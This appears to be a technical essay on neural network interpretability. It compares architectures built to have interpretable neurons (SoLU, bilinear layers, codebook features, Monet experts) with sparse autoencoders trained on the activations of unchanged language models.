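The assumption may not hold for every architecture. A mixture of experts, for example, can have far more neurons for a similar amount of computation. In their 2023 argument, Bricken and colleagues didn't say how many neurons would be enough, and there may be no such number. They raised the possibility that features have no definite count, because larger decompositions kept splitting them into finer ones. In that case, "fully monosemantic" might not describe a definite goal either.

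Having enough neurons also doesn't guarantee that they will be monosemantic. With three neurons and four features, a monosemantic solution reaches zero loss, but a single neuron with graded activations comes very close. Cross-entropy would then barely favor one solution over the other during training.

One-hot activation, in which only one neuron can fire at a time, is also an unusually strict constraint. A sentence can be in French, part of a contract and about property at once. A one-hot model has to leave some of these features out or use a single neuron for the combination. A network with several active neurons could represent each feature separately, but it would also have some room for superposition again.

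### Common and rare features

So far all the features have been equally likely, which is unrealistic for language. If A instead occurs on 70% of inputs and B, C and D on 10% each, the single binary neuron has a loss of 0.33 when it fires on A alone and 0.44 when it fires on A and B. The neuron is most informative when it fires on close to half of all inputs. If B, C and D are equally likely, a neuron dedicated to A is therefore better whenever A occurs on more than 40% of inputs.

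With many neurons, a much rarer feature can still be worth a neuron of its own. Suppose the same 1,000 features and 99 neurons, but with the second most common feature half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on, which is roughly the pattern of word frequencies. One feature per neuron now gives a loss of about 2.0, while the best arrangement gives about 1.0. It gives each of the 20 most common features its own neuron and spreads the other 980 over the remaining neurons and the silent state, about 12 to a state.

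Even if the argument is right, it predicts that some neurons will be clean and others mixed. This would be a problem for the original safety goal of listing every feature, because a rare feature could be the one that matters. But a researcher who wants a model with more interpretable neurons than usual could be satisfied with that result.

Which features share a neuron also matters. In the counterexample, every pair is equally good because all four features predict different tokens. If A and B predicted the same token, combining them would add no loss, and the loss of the mixed neuron would fall from 0.69 to 0.35. Combining features with similar predictions therefore gives a lower cross-entropy loss, and people may find some of these combinations natural. A neuron for Spanish and Portuguese text has two meanings in one sense, but it's much easier to understand than one for Korean text and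 HTTP requests. Without examples from the one-hot models, there is no way to know which kind of neuron they contained.

I don't think the counterexample justifies calling the whole architectural approach non-viable. It gives a good reason to expect that a network with too few neurons for its features won't be fully monosemantic when trained on cross-entropy. But it is weak evidence about how far an architecture could raise the share of interpretable neurons, and Elhage and colleagues had claimed that SoLU raised this share. Bricken and colleagues had a separate reason to doubt that gain, since SoLU seemed to make some neurons easier to interpret by making others harder.

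Anthropic's researchers also revisited an earlier toy study that two of them had worked on. In it, networks with strongly monosemantic neurons reached the same loss as networks with strongly polysemantic ones, which suggested that better training could select for monosemantic neurons without increasing loss. Later investigations on more realistic tasks indicated that the equal loss was specific to that study's task.

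### A second network

The alternative was to leave the language model alone and train a sparse autoencoder on its activations. The SAE takes the vector $h$ of an MLP layer's activations, converts it into a longer vector $f$ and tries to rebuild $h$ from that:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

The first step, the encoder, computes $f$, whose entries are the activations of the SAE units. The ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second step, the decoder, multiplies each activation by its unit's direction (a column of $W_d$) and adds up the results. The vectors $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned constants. Bricken and colleagues called the units "features", but calling them units leaves open whether they match the features the language model uses.

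Training minimises the average, over many activation vectors, of

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, is the sum of the units' activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, and it makes the SAE use few units at a time. Suppose two neurons always fire together with strength 1. Two SAE units, one for each neuron, would have activations totalling 2, whereas one unit pointing along both neurons needs an activation of only 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the single unit.

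The decoder directions all have length 1. Otherwise the SAE could shrink every activation and lengthen the directions to compensate, which would reduce the penalty without making the activations sparser.

Bricken and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 ReLU neurons. They trained the transformer on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, and then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on about 8 billion of its activation vectors. The SAEs ranged from 512 to 131,072 units. Some units stopped firing during training, so the researchers reset the inactive ones four times to respond to inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Training on more data made the units seem sharper.

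### Why squared error was supposed to help

An SAE is also a neural network with sparse activations, but Bricken and colleagues argued that the counterexample need not apply to it because it is trained with a different loss. Under squared error, they wrote, a monosemantic solution can do as well as a polysemantic one, and sometimes better.

In the four-feature example, suppose the model has to predict a vector with a 1 for the correct token and 0 for the other three, and is scored by squared error. If the neuron fires only on A, the error is zero on A. On the other inputs, the best prediction is one third for each of the three remaining tokens, which gives an error of 2/3, so the average over all inputs is 1/2. If the neuron fires on A and B, the error is 1/2 on every input, so the average is the same.

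In general, when $K$ equally likely features are sorted into $m$ groups, one for each state, the average squared error is $1 - m/K$, regardless of the groups' sizes. For 1,000 features and 100 states, the error is 0.9 whether the model spreads the features evenly or puts 901 of them in one state.

A small difference in frequency then breaks the tie in favour of the clean neuron. If A occurs on 34% of inputs and the others on 22% each, the squared error is 0.44 for the neuron that fires only on A and 0.49 for the one that fires on both A and B. Cross-entropy still favours the mixed neuron, with a loss of 0.68 compared with 0.73 for the clean one.

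This supports the claim that the loss function matters, but it doesn't prove that SAE units will be monosemantic. An SAE reconstructs activations rather than tokens, it usually has several active units, and the L1 penalty also affects which solution it finds. An SAE with too few units still has to group or omit some features. In the 512-unit SAE, one unit responded to base64 text. The 4,096-unit SAE had three such units: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. The smaller SAE had merged closely related features, which is a milder problem than mixing unrelated ones such as Korean and HTTP requests.

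An SAE's width may matter at least as much as the loss function. Researchers can give an SAE 256 units for every neuron without changing the language model. The one-hot argument depends on a shortage of neurons, and a larger SAE can reduce the corresponding shortage of units.

### Why they chose a weak algorithm

Dictionary learning is an old field, and it has more powerful algorithms than an SAE. Many of these algorithms take a set of directions and search separately for the best sparse combination to represent each activation vector. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods and reported significant problems with overfitting.

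Anthropic's researchers gave two reasons for preferring sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to classical dictionary learning methods. First, SAEs can be trained on very large datasets, which seemed necessary for finding rare features. Second, they worried that the classical methods were too powerful. Recovering a sparse vector exactly from a compressed one is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, and the language model certainly isn't solving that problem. A strong algorithm might therefore find features that the model can't read. An SAE encoder is one linear map followed by a ReLU, much like the first half of an MLP layer, so its ability to separate features should be similar to the model's.

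This worry is sensible, though Anthropic didn't demonstrate it on a real model. Choosing SAEs also had a practical disadvantage. In its May 2023 notes, Anthropic had described them as more fragile than full dictionary learning and more sensitive to training settings, even though its concerns about the other methods gave it reasons to prefer SAEs.

### The results on one layer

Bricken and colleagues focused on an SAE with 4,096 units, eight for every neuron. They set aside 168 units that never fired across 100 million tokens and another 292 that fired less than once in a million tokens and had other odd properties.

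One author then rated a random sample of 162 SAE units and neurons without knowing which were which. He gave each of 412 activation ranges a score of up to 14. The median score for SAE units was 12, which meant he had a confident, specific interpretation that also made sense of the unit's effect on the next token. The median for neurons was 0, which meant he couldn't form any hypothesis. The examples came from the whole range of activation, which avoided the main weakness of the SoLU evaluation.

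The difference is large, even with a single rater. But the neurons came from an ordinary ReLU model, and the researchers didn't rate SoLU neurons or the neurons of their one-hot models on the same scale. The experiment therefore shows that SAE units were easier to interpret than ordinary neurons, but not how they compare with neurons made interpretable by design.

One unit responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the unit fired. Arabic script made up 98% of tokens when the unit was strongly active but only 25% when it was barely active, so weak activations were less specific to Arabic here too. Removing the unit's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No neuron matched the unit, and the most closely correlated one responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

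The automated scores warrant more caution. Claude, Anthropic's language model, explained each unit and then used the explanation to predict where the unit would fire. Its predictions were much better for SAE units than for neurons. But when the team trained another SAE on a transformer with shuffled weights as a control, that SAE's units had an even higher median score than those from the real model. Many of them fired on one particular token wherever it appeared, which is easy to explain but is little evidence of what a model has learned. The human ratings did favour the SAE trained on the real model.

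Effects on the output are better evidence, because SAE training doesn't use them. Claude used its explanations of features and neurons to distinguish the tokens each one promotes from random tokens. Its accuracy was 74% for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Bricken and colleagues tested how much of the layer the SAE captured by replacing the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring the language model's loss. The loss rose 21% as much as it did when they set the activations to zero, so by this measure the SAE recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. An SAE with 131,072 units recovered 94.5%. They considered such percentages overestimates because setting a whole layer to zero is an especially bad baseline. In informal experiments, they reached similarly high figures by training a transformer from scratch with a small MLP.

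The post hoc approach had its own problem, which was cost. An SAE with 100 units per neuron would have about 20 billion parameters for a single MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, and Bricken and colleagues thought SAEs could cost more to train than the original model. They still considered this a better problem to have, because large AI companies are good at engineering and scaling. Seven months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

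## Why researchers outside Anthropic also chose unchanged models

Researchers outside Anthropic were training sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models before Anthropic published its case against architectural approaches. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, described the method in December 2022 in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. A second group published results on public language models in September 2023, a month before the one-neuron counterexample appeared, so the counterexample can't explain why either group chose the method.

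Like Anthropic, both groups started from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which had proposed dictionary learning. Conjecture's researchers thanked Trenton Bricken, later the first author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, for comments on their post, and Bricken also replicated their first result, according to *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. Their agreement on SAEs is therefore weaker evidence for the method than if they had arrived at it separately.

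### Data with known features

Because nobody knows a language model's true features, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge started with artificial data whose features they had chosen. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space as features and built each data vector by adding about five of them, with strengths between 0 and 1. Some features were more common than others, but each occurred independently of the rest. This independence is a simplification, since features of real text often occur together.

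They then trained SAEs on these vectors without telling them the directions. To score an SAE's dictionary, meaning its set of decoder directions, they found the closest learned direction to each true feature and averaged the similarities:

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \max_j \cos(d_j, f_g)$$

Here $f_g$ is one of the $G$ true features and $d_j$ is a learned direction. Suppose the true features are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the SAE learns $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The best matches are 1 and 0.8, so the score is 0.9.

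With a suitable sparsity penalty, the SAEs recovered almost all of the true features. They did so over a nearly tenfold range of penalties, and with dictionaries one to eight times the size of the true set. The result surprised Conjecture's researchers, who had thought an SAE might reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions. That did happen when the penalty was too weak, so a low reconstruction error alone doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features.

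### An unclear result on a real model

They next trained SAEs on the MLP activations of a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. The true features of this model were unknown, so they used indirect checks that had worked on the toy data. One check was to compare SAEs of different sizes, because two SAEs that have both found the true features should have learned mostly the same directions.

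The dictionaries mostly didn't match. The average similarity between them never went above about 0.4, so at most 44% of the units in the smaller dictionary could have had a match of 0.9 or better. The team also looked for units that had stopped firing, which on the toy data appeared once a dictionary had more units than there were true features. On the language model there were none, even with 102,400 units. The team took this as very weak evidence that the model had more than 100,000 features, but it could also have resulted from noise or too little training.

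If that number was right, the method would take an extremely large amount of compute. An SAE with 102,400 units on a layer of 1,024 neurons has about 210 million weights, nearly seven times as many as the whole language model. One of the post's authors later reviewed it, calling the language model results underwhelming and saying he strongly suspected that the SAEs were undertrained. The reviewer is evidently Sharkey, since he mentions supervising the second group. He also regretted publishing a specific number of features, because many people had read too much into it.

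Sharkey, Braun and Millidge got better results in a small follow-up, *Minor sparse coding update*. They made the toy data harder, with eight times as many features as dimensions, and the language model much smaller, with a residual stream of only 16 dimensions. The two sets of plots then looked more alike. They also described 31 randomly chosen units from the language model. Some had clear meanings, such as Greek letters or the full stop after "Mr", but they marked six as polysemantic or possibly so. Several others also seemed mixed, including one for both the word "parking" and the token "Im".

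### Public models and a causal test

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) provided the stronger evidence in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They mainly studied the residual streams of two publicly available language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M.

The researchers scored each unit's interpretability automatically. GPT-4 described the unit from five text fragments that strongly activated it, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the unit's activations on ten other fragments, five strongly activating and five random. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The first five units in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, so even by this measure some units had poor descriptions.

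On average, SAE units scored much higher than random directions, individual coordinates of the residual stream, and directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). The advantage shrank in deeper layers. By layer 4 of the smaller model, SAEs scored about the same as ICA, and in the final layer they scored only slightly higher than the alternatives.

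These comparisons provide little evidence about by-design neurons. The residual stream has no neurons, and Cunningham and colleagues found its coordinates no more interpretable than random directions, so those coordinates were an easy baseline. In MLP layers, many SAE units were more interpretable than neurons, but many others never fired. One dictionary had twice as many units as the layer had neurons, but fewer than half of those units were active enough to score, which left fewer usable units than neurons.

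The scores also don't show that SAEs had undone superposition. Dictionaries with fewer units than the layer had dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, although the larger ones reconstructed the activations more accurately. A better choice of coordinates might therefore be enough to explain the scores.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the units affected the model's behaviour. They used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They ran the model on this sentence and on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", and recorded the SAE units' activations for both. They then ran the first sentence again while changing selected units to their values from the second:

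$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_j - c_j)\, f_j$$

Here $F$ is the set of selected units, $c_j$ and $\bar{c}_j$ are the activations of unit $j$ on the first and second sentences, and $f_j$ is its direction. If a unit has activation 1 on the first sentence and 3 on the second, the edit adds two copies of its direction to the residual stream. The researchers measured how close the model's predictions after the edit came to those it made for the second sentence.

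In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, SAE units produced a given change with fewer and smaller edits than PCA directions. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage, which suggests that sparsity helped. But sparser dictionaries left out more of the activations, so even editing many of their units couldn't bring the predictions as close to the target. This experiment covered only one simple task, but it is better evidence than the descriptions alone.

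### The reasons they gave

Cunningham and colleagues explained in a short passage on related work that they kept the architecture unchanged because it is difficult to train a state-of-the-art model under additional constraints, and because the hoped-for gains in interpretability don't always appear.

Their citations only partly support this. They cited the SoLU paper for the difficulty, but its final design performed about as well as ordinary models. They cited work by Meister and colleagues for the lack of gains, but that work studied sparse attention, not MLP neurons.

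Conjecture's researchers gave a more technical reason for choosing SAEs. Many established methods find at most as many directions as a layer has dimensions, so they can't recover a larger number of features in superposition. Of the methods that can, SAEs were among the simplest and easiest to scale.

In December 2022, the first outside group to publish on SAEs was still undecided between using them and changing the model's architecture. The group wanted a method that could eventually interpret the most capable models, preferably many times during training, and feared that SAEs would need too much compute for this. They wrote that the alternative, models without superposition, looked "increasingly attractive" as it became clearer how much compute sparse coding required.

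### Cost, access and relevance

Nine months later, compute looked like less of an obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues completed one training run in under an hour on a single A40 graphics card, and they reported that training SAEs took orders of magnitude less compute than training the language models themselves. A small team could therefore run useful experiments. These results don't refute Conjecture's worry about large models, since the main dictionaries had only two units per dimension, compared with 400 per residual-stream dimension in Conjecture's largest.

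The low cost of using unchanged models probably mattered a great deal outside the large AI companies, though this is an inference from the circumstances. Researchers who want to test a new activation function have to train a language model with it, and ideally an ordinary one for comparison, whereas they can test a new kind of SAE on an already trained model that they download. Even a large company can benefit from using someone else's model. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind used SAEs trained on GPT-2 XL, a model released by OpenAI, and found a single unit for anger that changed the model's output more effectively than an earlier method did.

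Working on existing models also lets researchers learn directly about systems that people use, such as whether a commercial model has a worrying feature. Findings about a specially built model may not carry over to those systems. Studying existing models fit Conjecture's aim of interpreting the most capable models, and it became a practical advantage once companies applied SAEs to their own products.

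Using an SAE to study a model also doesn't make the model worse for its users. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the loss rose by about 0.47. A company wouldn't deploy a model with that large a penalty, but users get the original model, so the SAE's errors only make the researchers' explanation incomplete.

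This difference in who pays makes SAEs much easier to adopt, but it isn't evidence that they give better explanations. A researcher could reasonably choose SAEs for access and cost alone while believing a well-designed architecture would be easier to understand.

Social influence may also have contributed. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, by agarriga, attributes much of the method's popularity to Neel Nanda's charisma and the many enthusiastic young researchers he was mentoring. This is plausible in a small field, but it is one person's impression, and the same account wrongly places Cunningham and colleagues at Conjecture.

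### How much of the field moved

The largest AI companies soon applied SAEs to their own models. In 2024 Anthropic announced millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. A few weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had decomposed GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million patterns, as the software developer Simon Willison reported. Google DeepMind trained SAEs for its Gemma 2 models the same year.

By January 2025, SAEs had become "a popular tool" in mechanistic interpretability, according to the introduction to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites later work that applies them to problems such as search and removing knowledge from models.

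It's harder to say how many people changed approach. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) estimated that the field had perhaps 50 full-time positions, 17 of them at Anthropic, but did not divide them by method. Without a count of papers or staff by method, the claim that the field largely moved to SAEs rests on prominent projects like these.

Anthropic's interpretability team hired ten people during 2023, so a large part of it had arrived since the SoLU paper. Many researchers elsewhere may also have been new, starting with SAEs and never working on architectures. If so, the field changed direction partly because new people joined it.

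Nanda contributed to the SoLU paper and later, at Google DeepMind, to *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues). The later paper starts from recent evidence that SAEs find interpretable features. That evidence explains why someone would work on SAEs, but not why Nanda stopped working on architectures like SoLU.

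In the April 2024 updates, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic wrote that the team ultimately believed SoLU "wasn't the right approach to that specific problem". But they wrote this while announcing a new working group on interpretable architectures. They thought that investing in architecture now might save a lot of interpretability work later, and gave LayerNorm as an example of a component that makes circuits harder to analyse.

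The new group would be smaller than the teams working on dictionary learning, attention and circuits, and would work with the team that trains Anthropic's models. Six months after saying that architectural changes were not a viable way to get monosemantic neurons, Anthropic was again looking for new architectures, this time to make other parts of interpretability easier.

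## By-design work after 2023: bilinear layers and small experts

An architecture can make a layer easier to analyse without giving any of its neurons a clear meaning. Lee Sharkey, who had co-written Conjecture's report on sparse autoencoders, proposed such a layer in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (May 2023). He credits conversations with Trenton Bricken for starting his search. The note appeared five months before Bricken and colleagues published their case against architectural approaches.

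He worried that a large network might represent exponentially many features, too many for anyone to list. But people can understand a computer program from its code without going through every input it might receive. Similarly, if researchers understood how a layer builds complicated features out of simpler ones, they might not need the full list.

### Layers that multiply

A bilinear layer computes

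$$h = (Wx) \odot (Vx), \qquad y = Ph$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate. There is no activation function. Many recent language models already use something close to this, a gated linear unit, in which one of the two vectors goes through an activation function before the multiplication.

Neuron $a$ multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, using row $a$ of $W$ and row $a$ of $V$. Multiplying these out gives

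$$h_a = \sum_{i,j} W_{ai}V_{aj}\,x_i x_j$$

The output is therefore a sum of pairwise interactions, however many features the input contains, and a researcher can study each pair separately. This doesn't work for a ReLU neuron. In $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3)$, whether a small increase in $x_1$ has any effect depends on all three inputs together. As Sharkey pointed out, bilinear layers also let researchers take the algebra that Anthropic had used on attention-only transformers and extend it to models with MLP layers.

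Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, turned the idea into a working method. (Sharkey was a co-author.) They start by choosing an output direction, such as the one that raises the score of a particular token. If neuron $a$ contributes $c_a$ to that direction, the layer's output along it is a quadratic form:

$$x^{T}Qx, \qquad Q = \sum_a c_a\, w_a v_a^{T}$$

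Here $w_a$ and $v_a$ are the neuron's rows of $W$ and $V$, written as columns. Since $x_i x_j$ equals $x_j x_i$, one can average $Q$ with its transpose without changing any output, which makes $Q$ symmetric. A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, directions that the matrix stretches, shrinks or reverses but doesn't turn. The eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. With unit eigenvectors $e_k$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_k$,

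$$x^{T}Qx = \sum_k \lambda_k (e_k \cdot x)^2$$

The eigenvectors no longer interact, so the researcher can look at them one at a time, starting with those that have the largest eigenvalues. For a layer with 512 inputs, $Q$ has 131,328 distinct entries but only 512 eigenvectors, and often only a few matter much. The calculation uses only the weights, whereas an SAE has to be trained on a large sample of activations.

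### An example with two inputs

Suppose $x_1$ is large after a negation such as "not", and $x_2$ is large when the story so far makes a word like "bad" likely. A neuron with $w = (1,0)$ and $v = (0,1)$ outputs $x_1x_2$, and the symmetric matrix is

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue ½, and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue −½. Their contributions are $(x_1+x_2)^2/4$ and $-(x_1-x_2)^2/4$.

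| Input | From (1, 1)/√2 | From (1, −1)/√2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If only one input is present, the two contributions cancel. If both are present, only the positive contribution remains, so the layer detects the combination. (Because of the squares, it would give the same output for $(-1,-1)$.)

A different layer could compute the same function with two neurons, one equal to $(x_1+x_2)^2$ and the other to $(x_1-x_2)^2$, and output weights of ¼ and −¼. Both neurons have an activation of 1 when only the negation is present, and also when only the expectation of "bad" is present. Someone examining them individually would call them polysemantic. But $Q$ is the same for both layers, so its eigenvectors are too. The main difference from SoLU is that nobody has to interpret a bilinear layer's neurons, so it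 doesn't matter how polysemantic they are.

### Digits, clothes and children's stories

Pearce and colleagues first trained small networks with one bilinear layer to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They drew the leading eigenvectors for each class's output direction as images. The eigenvectors for digits mostly resembled strokes or whole digits. For the digit 5, the two most important ones detected its top stroke in slightly different positions. The eigenvectors for clothing detected edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large enough to matter, and keeping only a few eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

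People can see patterns in many images, so an eigenvector that looks like a stroke is weak evidence that the method works. A better test used a task from a public reverse-engineering challenge, where the right answer is known. The network had to label an image "true" if it resembled either a hidden target image or the negative of that image. A bilinear network trained on this task had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the target. Squaring makes the network respond the same way to the image and its negative. Other researchers had solved the original challenge using several methods, a hint and knowledge of the data. The eigenvector method needed neither the hint nor the data, but it doesn't work on the challenge's original network, which wasn't bilinear.

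The method was harder to apply to language models because it needs an output direction to start from. In an image classifier with one layer, these directions are the classes. A middle layer of a language model passes its output on to later layers, and nobody knows in advance which directions in that output are meaningful. Pearce and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of MLP layers in a six-layer, 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories.

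One SAE unit responded to negations and raised the scores of words like "good" and "safe". The layer's weights showed that it depended on a negation together with features that favoured negative words, much as in the two-input example. Two eigenvalues stood out, 0.62 and −0.66, and their eigenvectors alone predicted the unit's activation with a correlation of 0.66. The team says it cherry-picked this circuit.

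They also checked many units in three models, the largest with 335 million parameters. Two eigenvectors were enough to predict most units with a correlation above 0.75, counting only inputs on which the unit was active. The correlation depended heavily on how long they had trained the SAE. In one layer of the largest model, training the SAE 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the reconstruction error hardly changed. The method can therefore mislead when the SAE is poorly trained. The result is also slight evidence in favour of SAEs, because their training doesn't use the layer's weights, yet longer training led them to units that the weights compute more simply.

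### What the activation function was worth

Using bilinear layers sacrifices little performance, at least in small models. In 2020 Noam Shazeer found that in models of about 120 million parameters they did at least as well as ReLU or GeLU layers, and only slightly worse than SwiGLU, the gated layer that many current models use. Pearce and colleagues repeated the comparison with SwiGLU in six-layer models trained on children's stories. When both models saw the same amount of text, the loss was 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.321 for the SwiGLU model. The SwiGLU model needed 6% less training data to reach the bilinear model's loss. With equal training time, the gap nearly disappeared (1.337 and 1.336) because the bilinear layer is faster to compute.

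They also tried converting an existing model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. They gradually removed its activation functions over 120 million tokens, then trained it on another 280 million. Its loss ended about 0.05 above that of a copy that had the same extra training but kept its activation functions, and the gap was still shrinking. The conversion took 400 million tokens in total, compared with 3 trillion for TinyLlama's original training. If it also worked on much larger models, researchers wouldn't have to persuade a company to train a bilinear model from the beginning, but one run on one model is weak evidence that it would.

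Bricken and colleagues' argument about cross-entropy loss concerns how many features a neuron stands for, so it doesn't count against bilinear layers, but they don't refute it either. The residual stream on either side of the layer can still contain features in superposition, and Pearce and colleagues needed post hoc dictionary learning to name them. The eigenvectors aren't guaranteed to be monosemantic either, and because they have to be perpendicular, they can't separately represent a large number of overlapping features. Bilinear layers are better thought of as a complement to dictionary learning. An SAE suggests which features are present, and the layer's weights show how it computes one feature from others.

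### A codebook in a trained model

Researchers can also give a model meaningful units after its original training. Tamkin and colleagues took this intermediate approach in *Codebook Features* (2023), which appeared in the same month as *Towards Monosemanticity*. They retrained an existing model with a bottleneck that replaces a component's output with the sum of a few vectors from a fixed-size codebook. For an MLP layer, this replacement happens before the output is added to the residual stream.

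This resembles an SAE with units that are either on or off, except that the model's later layers receive only the selected codes from that component. A list of those codes is therefore a complete record of the component's output. The drawback is that researchers are studying the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

Even a complete record can be hard to interpret, because a model might use a pair of codes for something unrelated to either one, and ten codes can form 45 pairs. Bricken and colleagues' argument therefore still applies in part.

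### A quarter of a million experts

Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that mixtures of experts would need less superposition. But an ordinary mixture has few experts, and each is a large block of neurons that handles many unrelated subjects. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) gave every layer 262,144 experts, hoping that each would specialise in one thing.

The obvious obstacle is memory. An earlier design, PEER, uses experts with a single neuron each and stores them all separately. With vectors of 2,048 numbers, a million such experts need 4.3 billion parameters in every layer. Monet instead builds its experts from shared halves. In one version there are 512 bottom halves, which read the input, and 512 top halves, which write the output. Any bottom can go with any top, so there are 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts:

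$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x)$$

Here $U_i$ is a bottom half and $V_j$ is a top half, and constant terms are left out. The number of parameters grows with the square root of the number of experts, so quadrupling the number of experts only doubles the number of parameters.

The router scores the two kinds of halves separately and keeps the best few of each. An expert's score is the product of the scores of its halves, $g_i$ and $g'_j$, and the layer's output is

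$$\sum_{i,j} g_i\, g'_j\, V_j\,\sigma(U_i x) = \sum_j g'_j V_j \Big(\sum_i g_i\,\sigma(U_i x)\Big)$$

The right-hand side also shows why the computation is manageable. The model processes each bottom half once, adds up the results, and sends the total through the top halves, so it never has to run a quarter of a million experts separately. In practice there are several routing heads, each making its own selection. Two extra terms in the training loss encourage the model to use all the halves and to choose between them confidently.

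The saving complicates interpretation because the experts are not 262,144 independent units. Suppose a token needs experts (3, 7) and (4, 9). If one head selects both, it has to select bottoms 3 and 4 and tops 7 and 9, which also activates experts (3, 9) and (4, 7). If the four halves have equal scores within their groups, the two unwanted experts are as active as the others. This is a new form of interference that, like superposition, comes from having too few independent parts. The model can avoid it here by using a different head for each expert.

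### Evidence that the experts specialise

The basic unit in Monet is an expert, which may contain several neurons, so individual neurons need not have one meaning. Park and colleagues listed the tokens with the highest routing scores for selected experts. One expert responded to U.S. states and another to chemical formulas. Two experts responded to "Bay", one in "Bay Area" and the other in "Bayesian", which suggests that they use context and not just spelling.

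The token lists are less clean than the labels. Seven of the ten tokens listed for the "Bay Areas" expert were "Water", in names such as "San Diego County Water Authority". A different label, perhaps "regional names and agencies", might cover all ten. The chat version of the model also generated descriptions of its own experts. Its description of an expert that responded to "cartilage" included a thin protective membrane around organs. Lists of the highest-scoring tokens also leave out weaker responses, as the SoLU evaluation did.

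Removing experts gave firmer evidence. Park and colleagues assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability for that subject was at least twice as high as for any other. They switched off all the experts for one subject and tested the model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy in that subject fell by between 0.4 and 5.5 percentage points, while nearly all the changes in other subjects were under 2 points. Models of this size answered only about 35% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, so there wasn't much knowledge to remove.

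The effect was much larger for a version trained on computer code. Switching off the experts for one programming language reduced the success rate in that language by 9 to 31 points, and in the other languages by less than 2 points on average. In another experiment, switching off the 4.1% of experts most associated with toxic text reduced the expected maximum toxicity of the model's responses to toxic prompts from 0.80 to 0.66, with no loss on general benchmarks.

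These abilities are useful and show that the experts are organised by subject, but they don't show that each expert has one meaning. An expert that handled three unrelated aspects of Python would be assigned to Python, and switching it off would damage only the model's performance on Python.

### Monet against dense models and SAEs

Park and colleagues trained Monet models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, along with ordinary models based on Meta's LLaMA architecture. The better version of Monet splits each expert into left and right halves instead of bottom and top.

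| Ordinary model | Its average score | Monet model | Its average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770M parameters | 46.3% | 850M parameters | 45.3% |
| 1.3B | 48.4% | 1.4B | 47.8% |
| 3.8B | 52.0% | 4.1B | 51.1% |

The scores are averages over eight benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt. Monet scored slightly lower at every size despite having slightly more parameters. With five examples, the gap for the largest models was 1.7 points. This loss in performance is modest, though larger than SoLU's.

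The comparison with SAEs looks much more favourable. Replacing activations in Google's Gemma 2 model with SAE reconstructions reduced its average score from 57.1% to 47.3% when the SAEs covered MLP outputs, and to 33.7% when they covered the residual stream. In the experiment on removing subjects, the Gemma model with SAEs also got worse at nearly everything, which Park and colleagues attribute to reconstruction error.

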